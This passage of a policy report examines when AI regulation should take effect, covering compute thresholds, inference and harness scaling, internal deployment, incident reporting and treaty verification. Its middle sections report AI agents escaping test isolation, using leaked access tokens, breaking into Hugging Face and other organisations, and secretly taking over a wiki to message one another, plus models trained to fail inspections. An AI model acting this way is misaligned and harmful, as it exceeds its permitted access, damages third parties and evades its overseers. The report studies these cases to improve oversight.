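| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The harnesses differ in what the model remembers. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and replaces older parts of long conversations with a summary. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same level of effort, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens in total. The better score therefore came from the model no longer working out the same game again on every turn, rather than from more inference compute.

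OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output, when it was set to keep its reasoning and summarise old material.

OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses both settings in its own products, so the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent at least partly reflects what the standard harness took away. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize's defence is that every model should face the same conditions if the purpose is to compare them. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent on the standard harness, so most of Astra's lead over it came from the model. The result comes from games with fixed rules and clear endings, so it doesn't show how much a better harness would add to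 a model's skill at hacking or biology.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. This may be the more worrying example for a capability threshold, because Anthropic could have tested Opus 5 honestly before release and still not have known what another company's software would get out of it. Heim and Koessler's older figure, that improvements after training can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, already gave a reason to expect such surprises.

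### Working longer on each answer

A developer or user can spend more inference compute in two basic ways, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls sequential and parallel. In the sequential form, the model reasons for longer before it answers. In the parallel form, it makes many attempts and the best is picked, for example by a vote among the answers or a program that checks them. Each tenfold increase in compute often adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

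Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with training, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model with 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10,000 times the usual inference would have an effective compute exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its official compute would still be a tenth of the European threshold. The factor of 0.7 is near the middle of the range in the studies Ord cites, which equate ten times more inference with between three and ten times more pre-training.

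The rule breaks down when a technique reaches a plateau, beyond which extra inference adds nothing. Ord notes that many techniques had one, and that getting past it took substantial research. Most of the extra compute might be wasted if a GPT-4-level model were given 100,000 times the usual amount. A model that never makes the right move in an attack won't succeed by trying more often. But the plateaus were rising quickly when Ord wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

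The gains are also uneven. Inference compute helps most on tasks that have checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, and that would take people a long time. Hacking fits both descriptions, and its results can be checked because an exploit either works or fails. Making a pathogen fits less well, because checking the result may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks.

The compute needed for each answer limits this gain in a way that it doesn't limit gains from training. A company that uses 100 times the compute per answer can run only a hundredth as many tasks at once on the same chips. Ord thinks this could soften the first impact of a very capable model and make stolen weights less valuable to a thief who can't afford to run them. This is less reassuring about a single attack on a power grid than about an attempt to do millions of jobs with AI, because even a very long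 answer would cost little for one attack.

Ord considers keeping compute thresholds workable by adding a second, lower one. The law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and any model above about 10^24 FLOP whose post-training lets it benefit from a lot of inference. He admits that this makes the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear. Leading developers now train most of their models to reason at length, so the rule would probably work much like a plain 10^24 threshold.

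### Why the largest developers still lead

Regulators still have reason to care about pre-training, because the later steps work much better on a strong base. Shen and colleagues found this in chess. *A technical report on Composer 2*, by Rush, reports it in a commercial coding model, where lower prediction errors in pre-training led to better results from reinforcement learning.

The most capable models still come from companies with enormous amounts of compute. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the latest flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score between 97 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Several smaller models released in autumn 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, score below 6 per cent. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, so these figures may not all be directly comparable, but differences in memory settings are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

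Composer 2.5 is the strongest counterexample in these figures. Cursor started from a model that anyone could download and, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, reached third place on a leading index of coding agents. But Composer 2.5 depended on pre-training that Moonshot had paid for, and it specializes in one kind of work. Cursor is now working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times the total compute.

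Pre-training compute is a reasonable guide to which models might become dangerous with further work, but it doesn't rank them well. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. Meta's huge Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat smaller rivals. The leading companies were using their chips to run more experiments and serve more customers rather than to train much larger models. Epoch AI expected them to return to larger training runs once they had learned how to scale post-training.

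### One model and four triggers

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and releases the model. A few months later, it fine-tunes the model with another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and releases an update. Customers then connect the updated model to better software, and some later run it with 100 times as much inference compute.

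The last column below gives the model's success rate on a hacking test under the conditions available at each point in development. The rates are invented, but the last one assumes a steady gain of 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in inference compute, in line with the usual pattern.

| Step | Training compute so far | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | 2% |
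| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^25 | 15% |
| Later fine-tuning | 9.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| New scaffolding | 9.5 × 10^25 | 40% |
| 100 times the inference | 9.5 × 10^25 | 70% |

By Ord's rule, the final increase in inference is equivalent to using about 25 times (10^1.4) as much pre-training compute. On suitable tasks, the finished system might then perform like a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. Most of the gain in the table comes after the compute count stops increasing.

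Four triggers would lead to very different oversight of this model. The capability threshold here is a 50 per cent success rate, and the stage gates come before pre-training, reinforcement learning, staff use and each major release.

| Trigger | When it fires | Gains it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | A sixth of the way through pre-training, or before the run if the developer reports its estimate | The model is covered from then on, but no later gain changes its status |
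| 10^26 FLOP | Never, because the total stops 5 per cent short | All of them |
| Capability test | Only if somebody tests the model again with the new software and the extra inference | Scaffolding and inference, if testing ends with the update |
| Stage gates | Before each training step, before staff use, and before the release and the update | Scaffolding and inference, unless a new permission or a scheduled review brings the model back |

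The model falls just short of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Another 5 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning, which would cost about $3.5 million in chip time at the 2024 price, would bring it to the threshold and make hardly any difference to the danger. An estimate with the 30 per cent margin of error that the European guidelines allow couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold. If a different company did the later fine-tuning, the developer's own total would stay at 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company would have used 19 per cent of the original compute, too little to become the new provider under the European rule.

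Inference uses very little compute compared with training. At two operations per parameter per token, this model uses 10^15 FLOP for an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens and 10^17 for one a hundred times longer. An attacker who ran 10,000 of the long answers would use 10^21 FLOP, about 0.001 per cent of the training compute. At the same optimistic price, that would cost $700. A later section covers whether anyone could detect such use.

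Testers could try to anticipate the last two steps. Suppose that before the first release they give the model 100 times the usual inference, with the software then available. On the invented figures, it would score 15 + 30 = 45 per cent, which is still a pass. A warning level of 40 per cent would flag the model months before any customer got it to score near 70 per cent. But that depends on the testers having enough compute and on nobody finding a much better harness than theirs in the meantime.

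The stage gates at least set dates for such a test. At the release gate, a reviewer can ask for the generous version and reject a score from a bare model. But neither change after the update involves training, and an ordinary customer may not feel that either needs approval. A rule could require the developer to retest whenever it offers a new kind of tool or a much larger inference allowance. That would work while the model runs on the developer's servers, but if the developer has published the weights, the customer can make both changes on a rented machine without telling anyone.

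## Whether the trigger fires before harm

In the example above, most of the danger built up after release, as customers added better software and more computing power. But a model can also do harm before release. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. OpenAI never planned to release that model, so a trigger set at release would never have fired.

### What the law covers before release

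A developer may use a model for a long time before outsiders can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how four sets of rules treated this period as of January 2026. One of the four, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is a bill in the US Senate. The table combines the paper's findings with the European notification rule described earlier.

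| Rules | Training | Internal use | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice when the developer expects to pass 10^25 FLOP | Disputed | Detailed report on the model |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework | Regular risk summaries, and a review before "extensive" use | Public report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration with the state, and a safety framework | As in California | As in California |
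| Senate bill | Code, data and weights on request | The same, but the bill's main sanction doesn't apply | Ban on release if the developer hasn't complied |

The European rules are the hardest to interpret. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI *system* into service, which by its definition includes supplying a system for one's own use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, take this to mean internal deployment. For a general-purpose *model*, however, the Act mentions only placing it on the market. Kwon and Casper cite one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, which treats a model as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff usually need a model connected to tools and company data, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most models in everyday internal use.

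Two exceptions complicate this. One excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The other excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper would limit the research exception to cases such as models built for safety experiments, and wouldn't let a company claim it for work on its next product. Pistillo analyses the arguments on both sides and still calls coverage of internal deployment an open question in the May 2026 version of the chapter.

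Even if the Act applies to a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly get a general description of how the developer handles risk. The code requires a detailed report, with test results, only when a developer places a model on the market.

Internal models also change between reports. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools throughout February. If the company considers each change too small to matter, it may have nothing to disclose before its next scheduled report, even though the model could be much more capable by March.

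Officials may also need to know a model's training compute or its use to establish that a law covers it, but they can't demand those facts until they have established that it does. New York's registry will identify the large developers, but not the models they run internally.

Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on what a model does, regardless of what the developer calls it. Duties could begin when a company relies on a model for consequential work, when the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to check any of these. Duties could instead begin once a developer has used a set amount of inference compute on a model, which is easier to verify but a rougher guide to risk.

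### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it didn't intend to release. One of them, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls Internal Model 1, was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI was testing this model's hacking skills with some safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. Agents running on it, and some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped their isolated environment. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for material that would help them pass the test, and the agents running on Internal Model 1 did most of the damage.

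Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own network on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

Some unauthorised activity had started much earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 13 May used an access token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public. On 26 May, other agents used six such tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity contributed to the July attack. But even a trigger set at the first dangerous-capability test would have been too late to prevent agents from using other people's accounts, because they were already doing so during training.

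Most of the triggers in this report would have done little about the July attack:

- **Release.** OpenAI never planned to release the main model, so a release gate would not have applied.
- **Capability.** A capability threshold needs a test result, and the harm happened during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was already at OpenAI's High level, but that requires safeguards only before deployment.
- **Compute.** Internal Model 1 was probably large enough for a compute threshold to cover. But the European duties to manage risk and report incidents apply once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They might still apply through GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale and whose agents copied some private data.
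- **Company size.** A summary of internal risks sent to California under SB 53 at the end of June could have mentioned that agents had reached the internet in May, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't yet understand how serious this was.

Kwon and Casper's "reduced safeguards" trigger would have done better, because OpenAI had deliberately switched the safeguards off and the trigger would therefore have fired before the first test. A safety review before the May training runs would have come even earlier, but it would have helped only if the reviewers had doubted the isolation.

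### When an alarm changes nothing

OpenAI's internal controls failed in two ways. First, no alarm sounded. OpenAI used software to monitor the models' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the attack.

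In the other kind of failure, somebody noticed a problem but the response was too weak. This happened at least three times:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Days before the break-in of 11 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't learn how significant this was | 46 |
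| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed it and resumed testing on 7 July | 6 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, staff needed a rule that stopped the run by default. An earlier trigger would not have helped, because the alarm had already gone off and staff had investigated it.

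OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff found that the activity was real, so this rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert among the most severe.

A pause alone might not have been enough, though. OpenAI interrupted the tests on 5 July and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but one day after testing resumed, agents got back onto the internet through a different weakness. The duty to stop therefore also needs a standard for restarting, such as evidence that the model no longer tries to escape.

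According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis of the incident that covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. All three warnings in the table came before then, so the most detailed account of them is OpenAI's own.

### Anthropic's breaches and the September incident

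On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken out of tests. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions that they had got into three outside organisations. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to suspend its cyber evaluations on 23 July and review 141,006 past runs. Six had reportedly gone wrong, the earliest in April. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model. The article's figures need confirmation from a better source.

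If those figures are right, about one run in 23,500 led to a breach. An inspector who checked 3,000 runs at random would have had a 12 per cent chance of finding a breach. This was mostly the first kind of failure, in which no trigger fires, and it lasted up to three months. Triggers set at release would have missed the research model. For the other two, they could not have stopped any breach during testing before release.

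In the 20 September incident, an agent got through a gap in its isolation during training and reached an outside chatbot. By then OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools, and this requirement probably covered the run. The trigger worked, since the monitoring software caught the agent within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

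In July, agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Two and a half hours might have been fast enough to limit that attack, but a more capable model could leave less time. A review before the September run might not have helped unless it had found the gap in the isolation. That is a reason to combine stage gates with continuous monitoring.

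These incidents can't show how often earlier triggers would prevent harm. Investigators start from a known breach and trace the warnings that preceded it, but they also need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by a breach. If staff saw a hundred alerts a month like the one on 27 June, their decision to let the run continue would look more reasonable. Nobody can rerun July with a different rule, either. The cases come from two companies, both of which looked for problems and disclosed them. All of them involve hacking or unauthorised internet access, so they are weak evidence about other dangers, such as biological weapons.

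### Incidents as a trigger of last resort

If no trigger fires earlier, an incident can still bring in overseers. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served an investigative subpoena in September and sued on 16 November, 128 days after the break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. A state can bring such claims without an AI-specific law, but it usually has to wait until something has gone wrong.

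SB 53 does have an incident trigger. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- a theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that leads to harm
- harm from a catastrophic risk, for example more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures somebody
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

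The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the deception category excludes tests designed to elicit deception. The July attack caused no reported deaths or injuries, so deception is the category most likely to apply. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. But a lawyer could argue that agents that exploited a software flaw had not deceived anyone. The state might therefore have no clear right to a report on one of the year's most serious AI incidents.

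OpenAI has asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget. Two days after suing OpenAI, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers and emergency powers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

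European reporting rules have a similar gap. The code of practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but it sets no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm. In a separate case in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reports that OpenAI later filed an incident report with the European Commission. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so if a deadline had depended on OpenAI noticing it, the clock might have started late or not at all.

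In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) proposed eight criteria for an incident trigger, drawing on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as public health, finance and aviation. The criteria include whether AI caused the incident, whether it crossed borders, whether it was a near miss and how severe the harm was. They then worked through ten cases, asking at each step what evidence would have been available, and varied the details to see when the result would change.

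Under the criteria, five cases warranted international coordination, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign and a wave of sexual deepfakes. Two warranted an alert, and three were discarded. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to trace.

Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in current reporting rules:

- Most triggers require confirmed harm. The deception category in SB 53 is an exception.
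- Rules assess incidents one at a time. Each deepfake might look like a moderate harm, but at the peak, users of the Grok chatbot made about 6,700 an hour.
- Some legal definitions are hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its data whether a model has infringed "fundamental rights".
- Rules look for separate events, while some harms are continuous and have no clear beginning.

The study used its own criteria in the stress test, so its conclusions about existing laws come mostly from reading those laws. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the criteria would miss an incident or raise a false alarm, and other assessors might have classified some of the cases differently.

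The most useful proposal is a short list of events that developers must report even if nobody has been hurt. The World Health Organization has a similar rule for smallpox, which must be reported even if there is only a single case. For AI, the list would include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. The last of these might have required OpenAI to report in late May, when its agents got onto the internet without permission. But only OpenAI could have known, and as Gomez and colleagues point out, developers usually have the least incentive to report what they see.

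Incident triggers are still worth having because a report from one company can protect other companies' potential victims. If the unsigned article is right, Anthropic found its own breaches only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A law could require every large developer to search its records after a serious incident at a competitor.

### The case for waiting

Early triggers may delay harmless projects because reviewers can't test a model before it is trained. Kwon and Casper warn that overly broad rules could discourage useful research. Such rules could also create a lot of work. Spending one hour on each of Anthropic's 141,006 evaluation runs would take a reviewer about 70 working years. Under a practical rule, reviewers would have to approve the environment for a whole series of tests and rely on software to monitor each run.

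Early reports also contain valuable secrets, including how a company trains and evaluates its models. A leak could help competitors or foreign governments. Kwon and Casper think this risk is manageable, since banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already share confidential information with their regulators. But a new AI regulator would first need secure facilities and expert staff.

OpenAI has also argued that broad release can make AI safer. In an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI to cars, which became safer as societies improved roads and enforced seat-belt laws. Society can learn this way only from models that people outside the company can use, so the argument doesn't justify leaving internal models without oversight. It does support a quick review at release for models whose main risks are familiar.

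Some harms are almost impossible to find before release. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trial with 1,000 similar users would have about an even chance of including no one with these risk factors. Even if it included one such person, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had contributed.

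For harms like these, Gomez and colleagues propose triggers based on changes from a normal rate. Banks already monitor fraud this way, escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator might investigate if the share of users at risk rose from 0.07 to 0.1 per cent after an update. Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI has published figures on signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has measured how often conversations could undermine users' control over their own lives, so a regulator can't yet combine these into one baseline.

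## Whether an outsider can check that a trigger has fired

The developer usually holds the best evidence of whether a trigger has fired. A national regulator can order it to hand over its records and fine it for hiding any. A rival government has no such powers and has more to lose if the other side cheats, so verification is hardest between states such as the US and China.

The available evidence depends on the trigger:

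| Claim to check | What a national regulator can use | What a rival state can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A training run stayed under a compute threshold | Training logs, cloud bills, the developer's code | Chip counts, power use, satellite images |
| A model lacks a capability | Its own tests of the model | Very little without access to the model |
| A model is still in research | Permission records, usage logs, interviews with staff | Very little without inspectors in the laboratory |
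| A company spends less than a set amount | Audited accounts | Published accounts, if there are any |

As Iraq showed the nuclear inspectors, checking what somebody has declared is easier than finding what they left out.

### Chips, power and time

An inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can calculate the most computation they could have done. The hypothetical model from the first section trained on 20,000 A100 chips for 24 weeks. At full speed, that gives

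20,000 × 24 × 1.9 × 10^20 = 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose an inspector counts a developer's chips and finds that they can't have performed more than 10^26 FLOP during a training run. That limit holds even if the developer lied about the model's size and training data. But the same count couldn't confirm a claim that the run stayed under 10^25 FLOP. To confirm that, the inspector would need records of what the chips did and would also have to know that no other chips had contributed.

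*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 hardware-based methods are to practical use. Cloud providers' billing records are among the readiest. They already show the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips were connected. They don't cover a developer that owns its data centre, and no single provider can see all of a run that a customer has split among several clouds.

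Software can also use power and network activity to estimate whether a cluster is training AI. In cooperative conditions, such classifiers have been right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose a country runs 10,000 large computing jobs a year that it says are not AI training, but 20 of them are. If a classifier were 95 per cent accurate on both kinds of job, it would flag 19 of the 20, along with about 500 jobs that were not AI training. Inspectors could follow up 500 false alarms, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against a developer that disguises its training.

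Power use is a cruder signal. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, while the hypothetical run needs about 8 megawatts. Electricity records and infrared images could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published error rate for distinguishing the two.

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. One tamper-resistant design would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. They would add at most 400 million transistors, only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, so they would take little space. The obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months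 to 4 years for development, then 4 more years before enough chips have the feature. If work began now, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and late 2034.

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. The ratings rely on public documents, so they could miss secret progress by a chip company or a government.

Counting new chips is more promising because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), chips that have already been sold are much harder to trace, and compute would be harder to monitor if the chip industry became more dispersed or training were spread across many sites.

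Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. Baker reviewed three kinds of agreement, which aim to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used inspection system had no known major failures, though some weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. This record is encouraging but limited, because the strong systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and any undiscovered attempts would be missing from it.

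Baker thinks that checking large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if states prepare. They would need to find an affordable way to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and to start a limited inspection system early, with legal powers that they could extend quickly in a crisis. Secrecy about locations need not prevent this, since the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

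### Capabilities give off no signal

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) uses this example to show that AI lacks a comparable physical sign. A developer can fine-tune a model to break into computers without changing the size of its weights file.

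An inspector has to run the model to find out whether it has a dangerous skill. A national regulator can ask for a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, then test it with good tools and plenty of inference compute. Giving a rival state the same access would let it use the other side's best hacking system. The state being inspected could also train the model to fail the tests. Even if it didn't, a failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

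The inspector also needs to know that the model it tested is the model in use. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the company tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. Producing proofs took at least 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the model.

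Proving every reply would take too much chip time to be practical, but proving a sample could be enough. If a provider proved one reply in 1,000, its chip time would rise by about 7 per cent. A provider that secretly used a different model for 1 per cent of its replies would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught within 300 checks, as long as the inspector chose which replies to check after the provider had sent them.

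PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that proofs of which model produced a reply could help to check whether companies are obeying limits on the pace of AI. These proofs wouldn't show what else the model can do, or whether a stronger one was running on chips outside the system. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that its paper, formal proofs and working code all describe exactly the same protocol.

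### Is it still research?

Anybody can see that a company has released a model. The start of a large training run is harder to spot, but the run uses thousands of chips for months. Internal deployment is the hardest for an outsider to detect, because the same chips could be serving an old model to customers or a new one to the company's staff.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applies the hardware study's approach to 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling a model once it is in use. For fifteen of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. But a method gets the paper's top rating if its underlying technology is in commercial use, even if nobody has shown that the method would work for a regulator.

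Ansari then considers who might want to defeat each method. A model's developer, the company that runs it, the customer and somebody who fine-tunes it have different opportunities to cheat. For example, the company that runs a model can lie about which model it is, while somebody who fine-tunes one may be able to remove its refusals. Ansari rates none of the 20 methods as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case a treaty would have to handle.

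These ratings are mostly one author's judgements, based on evidence from four vendors. A second person rated seven of the methods, picked at random, and agreed exactly on five. On the other two, both verification methods, the second rater was one step more cautious. Weighted kappa, an agreement score that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without partial credit, the score was 0.53. Seven methods are too few to put much weight on either number. The finding about states is probably more reliable than the count of 15, because a government that controls the building, the chips and the staff can interfere with almost any software check.

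A low-tech alternative is to send inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. They could see whether staff were using a supposedly experimental model for everyday work, but they would also see nearly everything else, including how the company trains its models.

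Records of computer time would reveal less. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its chip-hours by purpose, such as research, internal use and service to customers. They argue that their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If the error applies to a company's total compute, a company with 500,000 chips could misreport 30,000 of them, more than the hypothetical training run needs. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant presents the same problem, because even a small percentage of a very large operation can be enough to matter.

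### What a declaration would give away

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks examines a possible agreement between the US and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before starting it, and could proceed only under monitoring. The agreement's purpose would be to warn each side about what the other was building, so that neither had to prepare for the worst. It wouldn't cap either country's capabilities.

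Laboratories, cloud companies and data centres would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint secretariat would compare a limited part of these records with lists of chips, and ask for access when something didn't match. To establish that a run stayed below the threshold, it might need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are, what data moves between them and what job they are doing. It could also learn from this how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

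If every large cluster reported its total computation each day, an undeclared run would show up within days, but so would every crash, and a rival could work out when a laboratory runs its experiments. A yes-or-no report every three months would reveal much less to the rival, but an undeclared run could continue for up to three months before anyone knew. A run the size of the one that produced Astra, which probably took four to six months, could be more than half finished by then.

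According to War on the Rocks, these problems make one another worse. Checks that provide more assurance also expose more secrets, and limiting that exposure leaves more doubt. Better AI analysis helps catch cheating, but it also extracts more information from harmless-looking data, including data stored years earlier. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use any remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

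The article proposes "filterability", which means that inspectors should learn whether a country is complying separately from any other information, and the country should be able to check exactly what they collected and kept. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a government.

This argument comes from the history of arms control, and nobody has measured how strongly one problem worsens another in AI. The two countries could also decide to accept some doubt. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. Neither country based its number on seismology, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hard ones to verify. An agreement that only provides warning can tolerate more error than a ban, because one missed run would cause a surprise without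 making the whole agreement fail. Such an agreement would still poorly serve a country that expected a small lead to become permanent.

### A treaty written in FLOP

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows what an outright ban might require. Its aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It uses compute thresholds well below the European one:

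| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report to an international agency before the run starts |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions the agency authorises |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with the same exceptions |

A report must include the training code and an estimate of the compute, and agency staff get supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run may start, though the agency can extend the deadline. During the run, the agency can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities. Under the draft treaty, compute therefore determines which runs are watched, and capability tests then determine whether they may continue. According to the draft, it would be preferable to set the limits by capability too, but they have to apply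 before there is a model to test.

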